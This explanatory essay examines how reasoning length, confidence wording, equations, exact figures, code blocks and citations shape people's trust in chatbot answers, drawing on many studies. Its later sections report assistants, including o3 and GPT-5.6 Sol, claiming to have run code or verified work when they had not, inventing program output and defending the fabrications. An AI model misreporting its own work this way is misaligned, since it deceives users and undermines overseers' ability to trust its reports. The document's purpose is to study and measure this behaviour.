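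Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models produce such assured explanations. First, developers train models partly on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Second, a model generates its explanation after its answer, so the most likely continuation may be text that supports the answer, even if the answer was doubtful. The models in this study are now several generations old, and the researchers chose questions that gave an even spread of model confidence, so the error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The effect of length depends more on the readers, who have probably changed less than the models.

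Longer explanations don't always increase agreement more than brief ones. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI's recommendation 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning, but the difference between brief and extensive reasoning was not reliable. Seeing any reasoning had a larger effect when people had relevant information that the AI lacked, and so had the most reason to overrule it. Agreement then rose from 77.3% with no reasoning to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, even though the researchers had told participants what the AI was missing.

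*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In each puzzle, participants worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer and did not rise further with the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

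Longer reasoning text may be less likely to lead to a right answer, so readers who take length as a sign of care could be misled. On four benchmarks, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median length of reasoning texts leading to wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of texts leading to right answers. Harder questions presumably explain some of this difference, since they take more work and produce more errors. But *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which examined ten reasoning models, found that shorter texts tended to be more accurate even among attempts at the same question. The share of failed steps in a text predicted correctness better than its length did.

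Even so, a single long text is weak evidence of a wrong answer, because the lengths for right and wrong answers overlap heavily in *U-Space*. The explanation in a chatbot's reply is also separate from the reasoning text that came before it, and its length depends largely on how the developer trained the model and what the user asked for.

A small experiment suggested that people might catch errors best when explanations are of moderate length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from a critical-thinking test, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5. In seven items, the researchers had changed only the conclusion, so that it no longer matched the analysis. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the wrong outputs when the text was short, 54% when medium and 31% when long.

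The advantage of medium length is doubtful. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 13% to 42% for short texts, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. More importantly, the researchers sorted existing texts into thirds by word count instead of producing each item at several lengths. There were only seven wrong outputs, two or three in each third, so one unusually obvious contradiction among the medium texts could have produced much of the difference.

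The low detection rates are more informative, because finding these errors required no specialist knowledge, only comparing the analysis with the conclusion beneath it. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But in two of the three length groups, people missed well over half of the wrong outputs.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

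A language model's internal probabilities can contain information about whether its answer is right, even if its explanation doesn't. For the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues compared the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter with those for the other letters. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". These measures distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for the people reading the explanations.

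Wording can pass some of that information on to the reader. In the length experiment, each explanation began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Participants gave lower probabilities when the explanation expressed doubt. But each question appeared with all three wordings, to different people, so a confident phrase didn't mean that the model was confident.

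The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the existing ratings where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not test a chatbot that adjusts its own wording.

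Recognising a doubtful answer did not help people find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer and then chose their own, and matched wording did not make their choices more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Matched wording is still useful to someone who can act on the doubt in another way, such as by looking the answer up.

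People may not like a chatbot that expresses doubt, though. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied 210 people who decided whether to accept an AI's placements in a shared task. Hedged wording was among the conditions with the best decisions, but participants rated those conditions the least smooth. Generic wording felt the most fluent, but people who received it accepted almost everything and made worse decisions than those who received hedged wording. A developer who chose between the two by asking users which was more pleasant would therefore pick the generic wording.

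### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The largest of these experiments also tested whether adding sources would help readers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people replies from an invented assistant called Theta to eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The replies included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

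ChatGPT wrote each explanation after being given an answer, right or wrong, and asked why it was correct. The explanations were therefore one-sided, like those DeepSeek V3 wrote for the exam problems.

| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

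People who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and for many of these the wrong answer is more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves.

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Participants rated replies with explanations as almost equally well justified whether the answer was right or wrong, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. Asking a follow-up question is one of the easier ways to discover a mistake, so an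 explanation can make an error harder to catch even if it doesn't make the answer more believable.

Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When a reply had both sources and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was about the same as for the answer alone. Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source. On questions where Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were. The sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a chatbot provides.

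Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not create these contradictions or assign them at random, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were easier.

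### When working gives a reader something to check

The Brazil explanation is a good example of checkable working. It contains two figures and a conclusion, which a reader can compare by division alone, without trusting the model or knowing the population of Brazil. A reply of just "yes" would have left the reader nothing to compare.

Working can also expose an assumption. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size and got the wrong number. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and realised the error. The size of a Go board is easy to look up, but the final number would have been hard to assess without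 knowing which size ChatGPT had used.

Readers can test some instructions by following them, but they may blame the wrong thing when the instructions fail. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people use two GPT-4 assistants for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. Experts scored the assistants' instructions between 37.5% and 65.7% for accuracy. Nobody completed a task in full, yet most participants described the help as accurate. One searched the menus for a "zigzag" option that, according to the researchers, did not exist, and wondered why the burden of finding it fell on the user. Others blamed such failures on their own inexperience or on having a different version of the software.

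The exam problems were harder to check than any of these. A reader who can't integrate by parts can see that R1's text contains an integration by parts, but not whether it is correct. For that reader, the working is mainly a sign that someone or something knew a method. Familiar steps, careful remarks and a confident final line can all accompany a wrong answer, so they should change the reader's confidence in the answer very little. This probably explains why people who found the reasoning helpful accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

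Finding an error in an explanation is a strong reason to reject the answer, but a careful reader who finds none has only weak evidence that the answer is right. In the experiment with Theta, contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. Because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had no contradictions, finding none gives a likelihood ratio in favour of a right answer of 12/12 divided by 9/12, or about 1.33. That would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 57%. With so few explanations, the ratio is only illustrative, and it applies only to checking for contradictions. Redoing every row of a long multiplication would catch far more errors, but it would not show whether the model had used those rows to get its answer.

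## Equations, exact figures and technical vocabulary

Like step-by-step working, equations, exact figures and technical terms may make readers who can't check them think that someone competent did the work. Psychologists have measured this effect by adding irrelevant equations or terms to a text, which should not raise a careful reader's opinion of it. Most of these experiments used explanations and estimates that appeared to come from people, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference.

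### An equation from another paper

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that some researchers there used mathematics to make their papers look more impressive. Eriksson tested whether this works in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), recruiting 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants.

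One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with this equation:

$$T_{PP} = T_0 - f\,T_0\,d_f^2 - f\,T_P\,d_f$$

The equation came from a 1984 paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published standard deviations.

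| Field of degree | People | Average advantage with the equation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

The overall advantage of 4.7 points is modest compared with the 21-point standard deviation of individual differences between the two ratings. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical skills find it hard to evaluate meaningless mathematics, which fits the differences between fields. Someone who often reads equations would probably notice that nothing explains what T and d stand for.

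As Eriksson acknowledges, the experiment can't show that training makes the difference, because participants weren't randomly assigned their degrees. People who choose to study mathematics may already be more sceptical of it. They may also be more used to equations, which are ordinary in an engineering abstract but unusual enough in education research to suggest extra effort. Experience of reading research did not appear to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson also lists medicine among the fields that showed no effect, but it had only 16 participants, too few to tell.

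Commenters on *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, raised other objections. One pointed out that abstracts in some fields mention a surprising result that only the full paper sets out, so a reader might reasonably give credit for an unexpected model. Another thought the word "model" was what impressed readers. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group saw an extra sentence without an equation. The post's author took the result only as evidence that irrelevant mathematics sometimes impresses readers who don't understand it. That seems right, and it is enough to make an equation a doubtful sign of competence for readers who can't follow it.

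### Irrelevant neuroscience

Researchers have studied technical vocabulary for longer, mostly by adding neuroscience to explanations of behaviour. Weisberg and colleagues began this research in 2008 with good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added statement that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. That statement gives the effect a location in the brain, but no reason why people misjudge what others know.

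Adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

Later studies mostly support a small effect that depends on expertise. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found the effect in experiments with 385 college students, and adding brain images to the text made no further difference. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 430 people in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. It also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople, which was stronger on their satisfaction and sense of understanding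 than on how convincing they found the material. A chatbot user could likewise feel better informed after a technical reply without being much more likely to believe it.

The effect isn't universal. Väth and colleagues also had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad explanation's. Results varied widely from year to year, and the pattern settled only after about 400 students had taken part, so a single small study could easily have produced the opposite result.

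Jargon may not explain the appeal of such additions. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that jargon such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than a plain reference to brain scans. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people prefer "reductive" explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. They asked 259 people to rate explanations from six sciences on a scale from −3 to 3. One item asked why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The reductive versions added that aggression is associated with high testosterone, which doesn't help explain why the lizards respond to rivals. The versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words, so length could not account for the results.

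Explanations with irrelevant reductive detail averaged 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The quality of the explanation had an effect more than five times as large, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. In social science the effect of reductive detail reversed, and explanations that added psychology scored lower than those that did not. Prestige doesn't explain the reversal, because participants had rated psychology above social science for rigour, difficulty and standing.

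The general preference for reductive detail now looks doubtful. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to find it in three preregistered experiments, even though some of the materials were identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. An earlier student replication also failed, according to FORRT's online replication entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That failure is weaker evidence because the students also did not clearly reproduce the much larger difference between good and bad explanations.

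A chatbot could add the same kind of detail to a calculation, for example by attributing the savings balance to "double-precision floating-point arithmetic", a standard way for computers to store and process numbers. The phrase refers to a lower-level process but, like a placebic explanation, would fit any balance. The neuroscience results suggest that the phrase might make some readers feel they understand where the number came from, but give little reason to expect a large effect on whether people believe the number.

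### Charts and formulas in advertising

In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive and raised people's belief that a product worked, presumably because people associate them with science. Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* quotes Tal's advice to "use more graphs" for anyone who only wants to convince people.

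The advice hasn't held up well. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) reports four replications with 623 people in total. Text about a drug was no more persuasive with a chart than without one, and was sometimes less so. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, but probably only very slightly. A chart that looks trivial to a researcher may still help a reader judge the size of an effect, so a reader who believes a claim more after seeing one has not necessarily been swayed by decoration.

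These replications tested charts, so they don't show whether a formula can persuade people. The original paper is weak evidence that it can. Wansink later retracted some papers, and Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018) describes a BuzzFeed investigation into how he manipulated data to get results that would appeal to the media. Eriksson's experiment is better evidence about equations, although it measured how people rated the quality of research, not whether they believed a claim.

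### Why exact figures suggest a calculation

Exact figures can affect readers who know no mathematics. If a friend says a journey takes 47 minutes, most people would assume the friend timed it or looked it up, whereas "about three quarters of an hour" could be a guess. The philosopher Paul Grice described the norms behind this inference. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and say only what they have grounds to believe. By those norms, a speaker should give an exact figure only if they can support it and the listener needs that precision.

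Precision carries some information in human estimates. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people gave estimates under uncertainty, those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and the people who gave them were more confident. The number of figures also provided some information beyond people's stated confidence.

Listeners use exact figures to judge speakers. In experiments that Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published in 2014, volunteers judged other people's answers to geography questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that they thought people who gave answers such as 20.85 miles were more confident than those who answered 21 miles. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed prices in a game, with suggestions from an audience, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment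 confidence*. They preferred advisers who suggested figures such as $63 to those who suggested $60.

People seem to respond to precision only when they think someone chose it for a reason. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) asked 112 people to estimate what a shop pays for a DVD drive that it sells for either $30 or $29.75. When the shop quoted the price, estimates averaged $8.20 below the round figure but only $4.70 below the exact one, so the exact price had more influence. Other participants saw a computer program apparently collect prices from three shops and calculate the average. Their estimates averaged $7.60 below the round figure and $8.10 below the exact one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

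The effect of an exact figure also depended on its relevance. In a second study, some people were told that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy had made 50% of his shots, and others were told 50.2%. The exact figure raised estimates for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0% to 47.3%, but had no reliable effect on estimates for the player ranked 108th. In experiments published in 2012, Zhang and Schwarz had also found that "120 minutes" influenced people more than "2 hours", but not when the speaker seemed untrustworthy or lacked expertise.

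It isn't obvious which half of the DVD experiment a chatbot resembles. A chatbot is a computer program, so readers may expect exact figures from it and attach no meaning to them, but it also converses and may seem to choose its words as a person would. Participants who saw the program had also watched it "calculating", so they had reason to think that it had calculated both prices, and the extra digits could add no further evidence of this. A chatbot user who is unsure whether any calculation took place might still take the digits as a sign that it did. The experiment can't settle this, and it had only about 28 people in each group, so it would be worth repeating even for shop prices.

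### Why extra digits cost a model almost nothing

When a person gives a precise figure, it suggests that they calculated it, partly because precision takes effort. Someone doing long division on paper needs another step for every digit of the answer. A pocket calculator does this without effort but still computes each digit, whereas a language model can generate digits, like any other tokens, without calculating them. In a vocabulary with three-digit tokens, 0.6 might take three tokens ("0", "." and "6") and 0.6002 might take four ("0", ".", "600" and "2"). The three extra digits add one token, whether or not the model calculated them.

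The number of digits also depends on the arithmetic. In the savings example, wrongly using simple interest gives €6,400, which looks like a rough estimate. The correct answer, €6,584.05, looks more carefully calculated only because compound interest rarely comes to a round number.

An answer given to four significant figures can still be badly wrong. In the chat logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied, a user pasted in what looked like a homework problem asking for Earth's effective temperature, the temperature at which a planet would radiate as much energy as it absorbs from its star if it were an ideal emitter. The assistant worked through the calculation and gave the answer as "approximately 0.6002 K". The expected value is about 255 K, or −18°C. The user moved on to the next problem without comment, but we can't tell from the log whether they believed the answer or checked it elsewhere.

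The standard formula is

$$T = \left(\frac{S(1-A)}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

where S is the power of sunlight reaching each square metre that faces the Sun at Earth's distance (about 1,361 watts), A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3), and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. The fraction comes to about 4.2 × 10⁹, and its fourth root is 254.6. A planet at 0.6002 K would radiate about 32 billion times less energy than that. It would also be colder than empty space, which is at about 2.7 K.

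Even the correct calculation doesn't justify four figures. Changing A from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the result by almost a degree, so the last digit of 254.6 means little unless A is known more precisely. Someone who understands the formula would probably write 255 K, which makes the rounder answer the better sign of understanding in this case.

Readers can check an exact figure in ways that an approximation like "about 32 million" doesn't allow. For example, the product of 4,827 and 6,593 must end in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21, so a reader can reject any exact answer that ends in another digit.

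Checking whether a figure is plausible is less reliable. Readers would easily reject 0.6002 K, but a model that failed to subtract the reflected sunlight would get 278.3 K, or about 5°C. That is nearly 24 degrees too high, yet many readers would find it more believable than the correct −18°C, because Earth's surface, which the atmosphere warms, averages about 15°C.

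## Code blocks, printed output and claims to have used a tool

A chatbot can also present a figure as the output of a program, with a few lines of Python above it and the word "Output:" in between. This suggests a calculation more strongly than extra digits do, because it appears to show both the program and its result. But a model that can't run code can still write the code, the word and the number. The shaded box around them is no better evidence, because chat software draws one around any text the model places between certain markers, whether or not it is code.

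### Writing code, predicting its output and running it

In the savings example, the chatbot might reply with this line of Python, with 6584.05 underneath:

```
print(round(5000 * 1.035**8, 2))
```

The model needed the formula for compound interest to write the line of code. A computer may then have run the line and returned 6584.05, or the model may have generated that number as a likely continuation of the text.

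Models learn to predict output because tutorials, textbooks and forum answers often show a piece of code followed by its result. After a code block, a model is therefore likely to write "Output:" and then a result in the right format. It can do this without running the code or intending to mislead anyone.

Models often predict the output of simple code correctly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that exercises from introductory Python lessons are common in training text, so a model may give the right output without running them. A user who tests a chatbot with `print("ab" * 3)` will probably see `ababab` whether or not the system runs the code, and so will learn almost nothing about whether it can.

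Output is harder to predict when a program takes many steps and its result follows no familiar pattern. In the chat logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied, one user asked for 56^79 times 9206, a number with 143 digits, and the assistant offered a Python script. When the user asked what Python would output, the assistant replied that it had no interpreter. If a chatbot immediately printed all 143 digits correctly, that would be strong evidence that a program had produced them.

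If the model works out 5,000 × 1.035⁸ internally or in its reasoning text before printing 6584.05 under the code, the predicted result still counts as computed. But no program ran, so the system did not compute the answer in the way the code block suggests.

### Requests that the assistant could not carry out

The chat logs come from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot. For the 2026 version of their study, O'Brien and colleagues used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code. They then annotated 754 by hand and found 450 in which a prompt presupposed an ability the assistant lacked.

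| What the prompt presupposed | Conversations | Share with an explicit correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online resource | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculating, like a calculator or algebra program | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running a program | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing an image, plot, sound or video | 62 | 62.9% |

Four rarer kinds of request, such as asking the assistant to recall an earlier conversation, appeared in between five and eight conversations each.

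An explicit correction is a statement such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access" anywhere in the assistant's side of the conversation. The researchers counted these with an automated text search, which misses indirect corrections, so the shares are approximate. The shares for running programs and calculating may also overstate how often the assistant corrected people in general, because the researchers did not count conversations in which the user seemed satisfied with a script instead of a result, and those are less likely to contain a refusal.

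Almost two thirds of the conversations in which someone asked the assistant to run a program contained no explicit correction. Corrections were far more common when people asked for images or other media, probably because a text-only system can't fake a picture as easily as a number.

These logs show what people's prompts presupposed, which may differ from what people believed. Someone who writes "can you run the above code and test if it works" may think the assistant can do it, or may be trying to find out. Others may have pasted in homework without thinking about what the assistant could do. The researchers flagged 18 of the 84 conversations about running programs as possible coursework, and one of those 18 contained the instruction "Click Run and read the output in the console". The automatic screening will have missed some requests to run programs, so the counts are not estimates of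 how common such requests are.

The researchers used scrambled internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individuals and found that 7 of the 70 people who asked the assistant to run a program did so in more than one conversation. The figure was 26 of 144 for reading web pages and 0 of 62 for images and other media. One explanation for the difference is that a missing picture is an obvious failure, whereas invented output can look like success. But people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot altogether, and it isn't possible to tell from the logs which explanation is right.

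### Two sums that come to 389

The assistant sometimes replied clearly, as when a user asked whether it had called a function and it said that it could not run the code itself. In about half of the calculation conversations, it introduced Python that the user had not mentioned, often instead of the answer. Several users kept asking for the number, and one said they wanted "just a normal math question".

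In other replies, the assistant gave a result without saying how it had reached it, or claimed to have run code when it had not. When asked to show what some code would produce, it replied "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and printed plausible output. In another reply, the assistant said that it could not execute code "in real-time in the traditional sense" but could run a simulation "in my environment", although it had no such environment.

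The most revealing case is one that O'Brien and colleagues label C176. A user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a Python script to search for combinations, then printed an "Output" block with two answers:

- 30 + 105 + 248 + 6 = 389
- 248 + 101 + 26 + 14 = 389

Both sums are correct, so a user who checked only the addition would have found nothing wrong. But neither 6 nor 14 was in the user's list. A script that searches a list for combinations can't return numbers that are not in it, so this output did not come from running such a script on the user's numbers.

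The invented number comes last in both combinations, which may be a clue to how the error arose. Once the model had printed 30, 105 and 248, which add up to 383, only 6 would complete the sum. After 248, 101 and 26, only 14 would. The model may have given more weight to reaching the total than to using numbers from the list. This is a guess, but the model seems more likely to have predicted what a correct answer would look like than to have searched for one. A program could easily have checked every combination, because eleven numbers have only 2,047.

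Another user asked the assistant for the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in a neural network. The assistant answered 7,155,072, but its own script returned 6,565,536 when the user ran it. Asked about the difference, the assistant replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error", although no human had calculated its original answer.

Running the code is less useful as a check when the output is random. In a chess-style game, a user told the assistant to call a function that returns a random number from 1 to 8, and the assistant reported that it had returned 3. Any number in that range was possible, so the 3 was no evidence that anything had run. When the user later asked whether it had made the numbers up, the assistant called them "purely hypothetical examples". A different user asked for random numbers generated with the seed 42069. A seed fixes a random-number generator's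 sequence, so anyone with the same software could check that output.

Readers can also easily misread the wording around a result. One user pasted in a table and asked for correlations and significance tests. The assistant wrote code for the calculation, then listed values after the words "The output of this code would be". "Would be" correctly implies that the code had not run, but a reader who skips to the numbers will probably treat them as results.

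### False claims from o3 to GPT-5.6

The models behind that assistant are now several generations old, but more capable models have made similar claims. In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no code tool in those tests, yet it claimed to have run Python on a laptop. Transluce found that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" (quoted in O'Brien et al.) and defended the fabrications when users challenged them.

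Transluce suggested several possible causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers may give a model no incentive to report that it can't do something. A model trained with a code tool may act as if it still has one when it doesn't. Training a model to be agreeable may also make it agree when a user assumes it ran code. The model also did not have access to its reasoning text from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to produce a plausible account.

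According to OpenAI, the release version of o3 had access to Python and web browsing, so "I ran this in Python" could be true of the product even though it was false of the version that Transluce tested.

It is hard to tell from the reply alone whether such claims are mistakes or lies. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for the result of some code, and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written because it mattered that the answer was correct. They argue that when a model claims to have completed a request beyond its abilities, its reasoning text often shows that the deception is intentional. In models without reasoning text, they note, the same claim could be a hallucination or an attempt to please the user. They suggest that the behaviour may result from deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI uses to train models to reason about written rules, but also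 offer other hypotheses.

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now tries to estimate how often it will mislead users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method, in which the new model rewrites the last reply in past conversations and another model labels the results. When the rate of a problem changed significantly between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

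This work uncovered a problem that was almost the reverse of invented execution. GPT-5.1 did run its browser tool, but used it as a calculator and told users that it had searched the web. According to a passage quoted by Jayjader, a forum user, and apparently written by OpenAI, the cause was a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, includes this behaviour among its checks for deception.

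OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 showed some kinds of deceptive behaviour more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking and others less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, uses a simulation to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent the completion of its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. The simulation found no cases of the model passing off a calculation as a search.

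The 30% figure is uncertain. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, at which about one in ten unchanged categories would by chance appear to have changed. Its simulated rates typically differed from real ones by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations should remove some of that error. Misrepresenting completed work is also a broad category that can include false claims about tasks that don't involve code.

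The text of these three system cards gives no absolute rate for false claims to have run a program. To judge how far to trust such a claim, a reader would also need to know how often the model makes it truthfully. In an invented example, a model falsely claims to have run code in 1 of every 10,000 replies. If it makes the claim truthfully in 99 of the others, 99% of its claims are true, but if it does so in only one other, half are false.

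OpenAI had five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that contained the two sums to 389. Researchers outside the company could run a similar test to count how often newer models say they ran code when they have no tool for it.

Having tools doesn't prevent false claims. While working on an internal research draft at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the text to falsely say that it had computed and verified an equation. The accompanying script only assigned the known answer. In tests where tools were unavailable, OpenAI also found cases in which the model recognised the problem in its reasoning text but still presented unverified work as complete in its reply. ChatGPT users, who don't see the full reasoning text, could easily miss this.

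### Citations as a sign of having looked something up

A citation suggests that a chatbot consulted a source, much as printed output suggests that it ran a program. The assistant in the chat logs could do neither, but it sometimes wrote as if it had read a web page. When one user asked it to look at some documentation, it gave "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page.

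In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations make people trust a chatbot more. They had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or random ones from earlier participants' questions.

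Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so the presence of a citation seems to have mattered more than the number.

The researchers added even the relevant citations after ChatGPT had written its answers. They searched Google for pages that matched each finished answer and attached the top results. These citations raised trust and could help a reader check the answer, but they were no evidence that ChatGPT had looked anything up.

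The result for random citations is less clear. The paper reports that even random citations increased trust. In its main analysis, which adjusts for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones scored 0.27 points lower, which is only about 0.13 points above no citations. The first two estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the 0.13-point difference could well be due to chance. The paper's direct comparison with uncited answers covers only random citations that people had checked, and it found no significant difference in trust.

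It is also hard to explain why random citations did worse than relevant ones. Both appeared as numbers in brackets, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations, so in most cases they could not tell that a citation was irrelevant. The gap may partly reflect chance differences between the groups. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more reliable than they are.

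People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as support for the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have begun to doubt it after seeing an unhelpful web address. The experiment measured trust but not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, real sources lowered agreement with wrong answers, so citations can do more than reassure people when they lead to useful evidence.

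### What the code itself adds

According to O'Brien and colleagues, studies done before language models found that simply seeing a spreadsheet produce values made users more confident in it, even with no indication of whether the values were right. People were also far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

A spreadsheet calculates its values, so wrong ones usually come from a mistaken formula or bad data. Printed output in a chat can be wrong for the same reasons, or because no code ran. People who expect a chatbot to work like a spreadsheet may look for errors in the code without considering that the code might not have produced the output.

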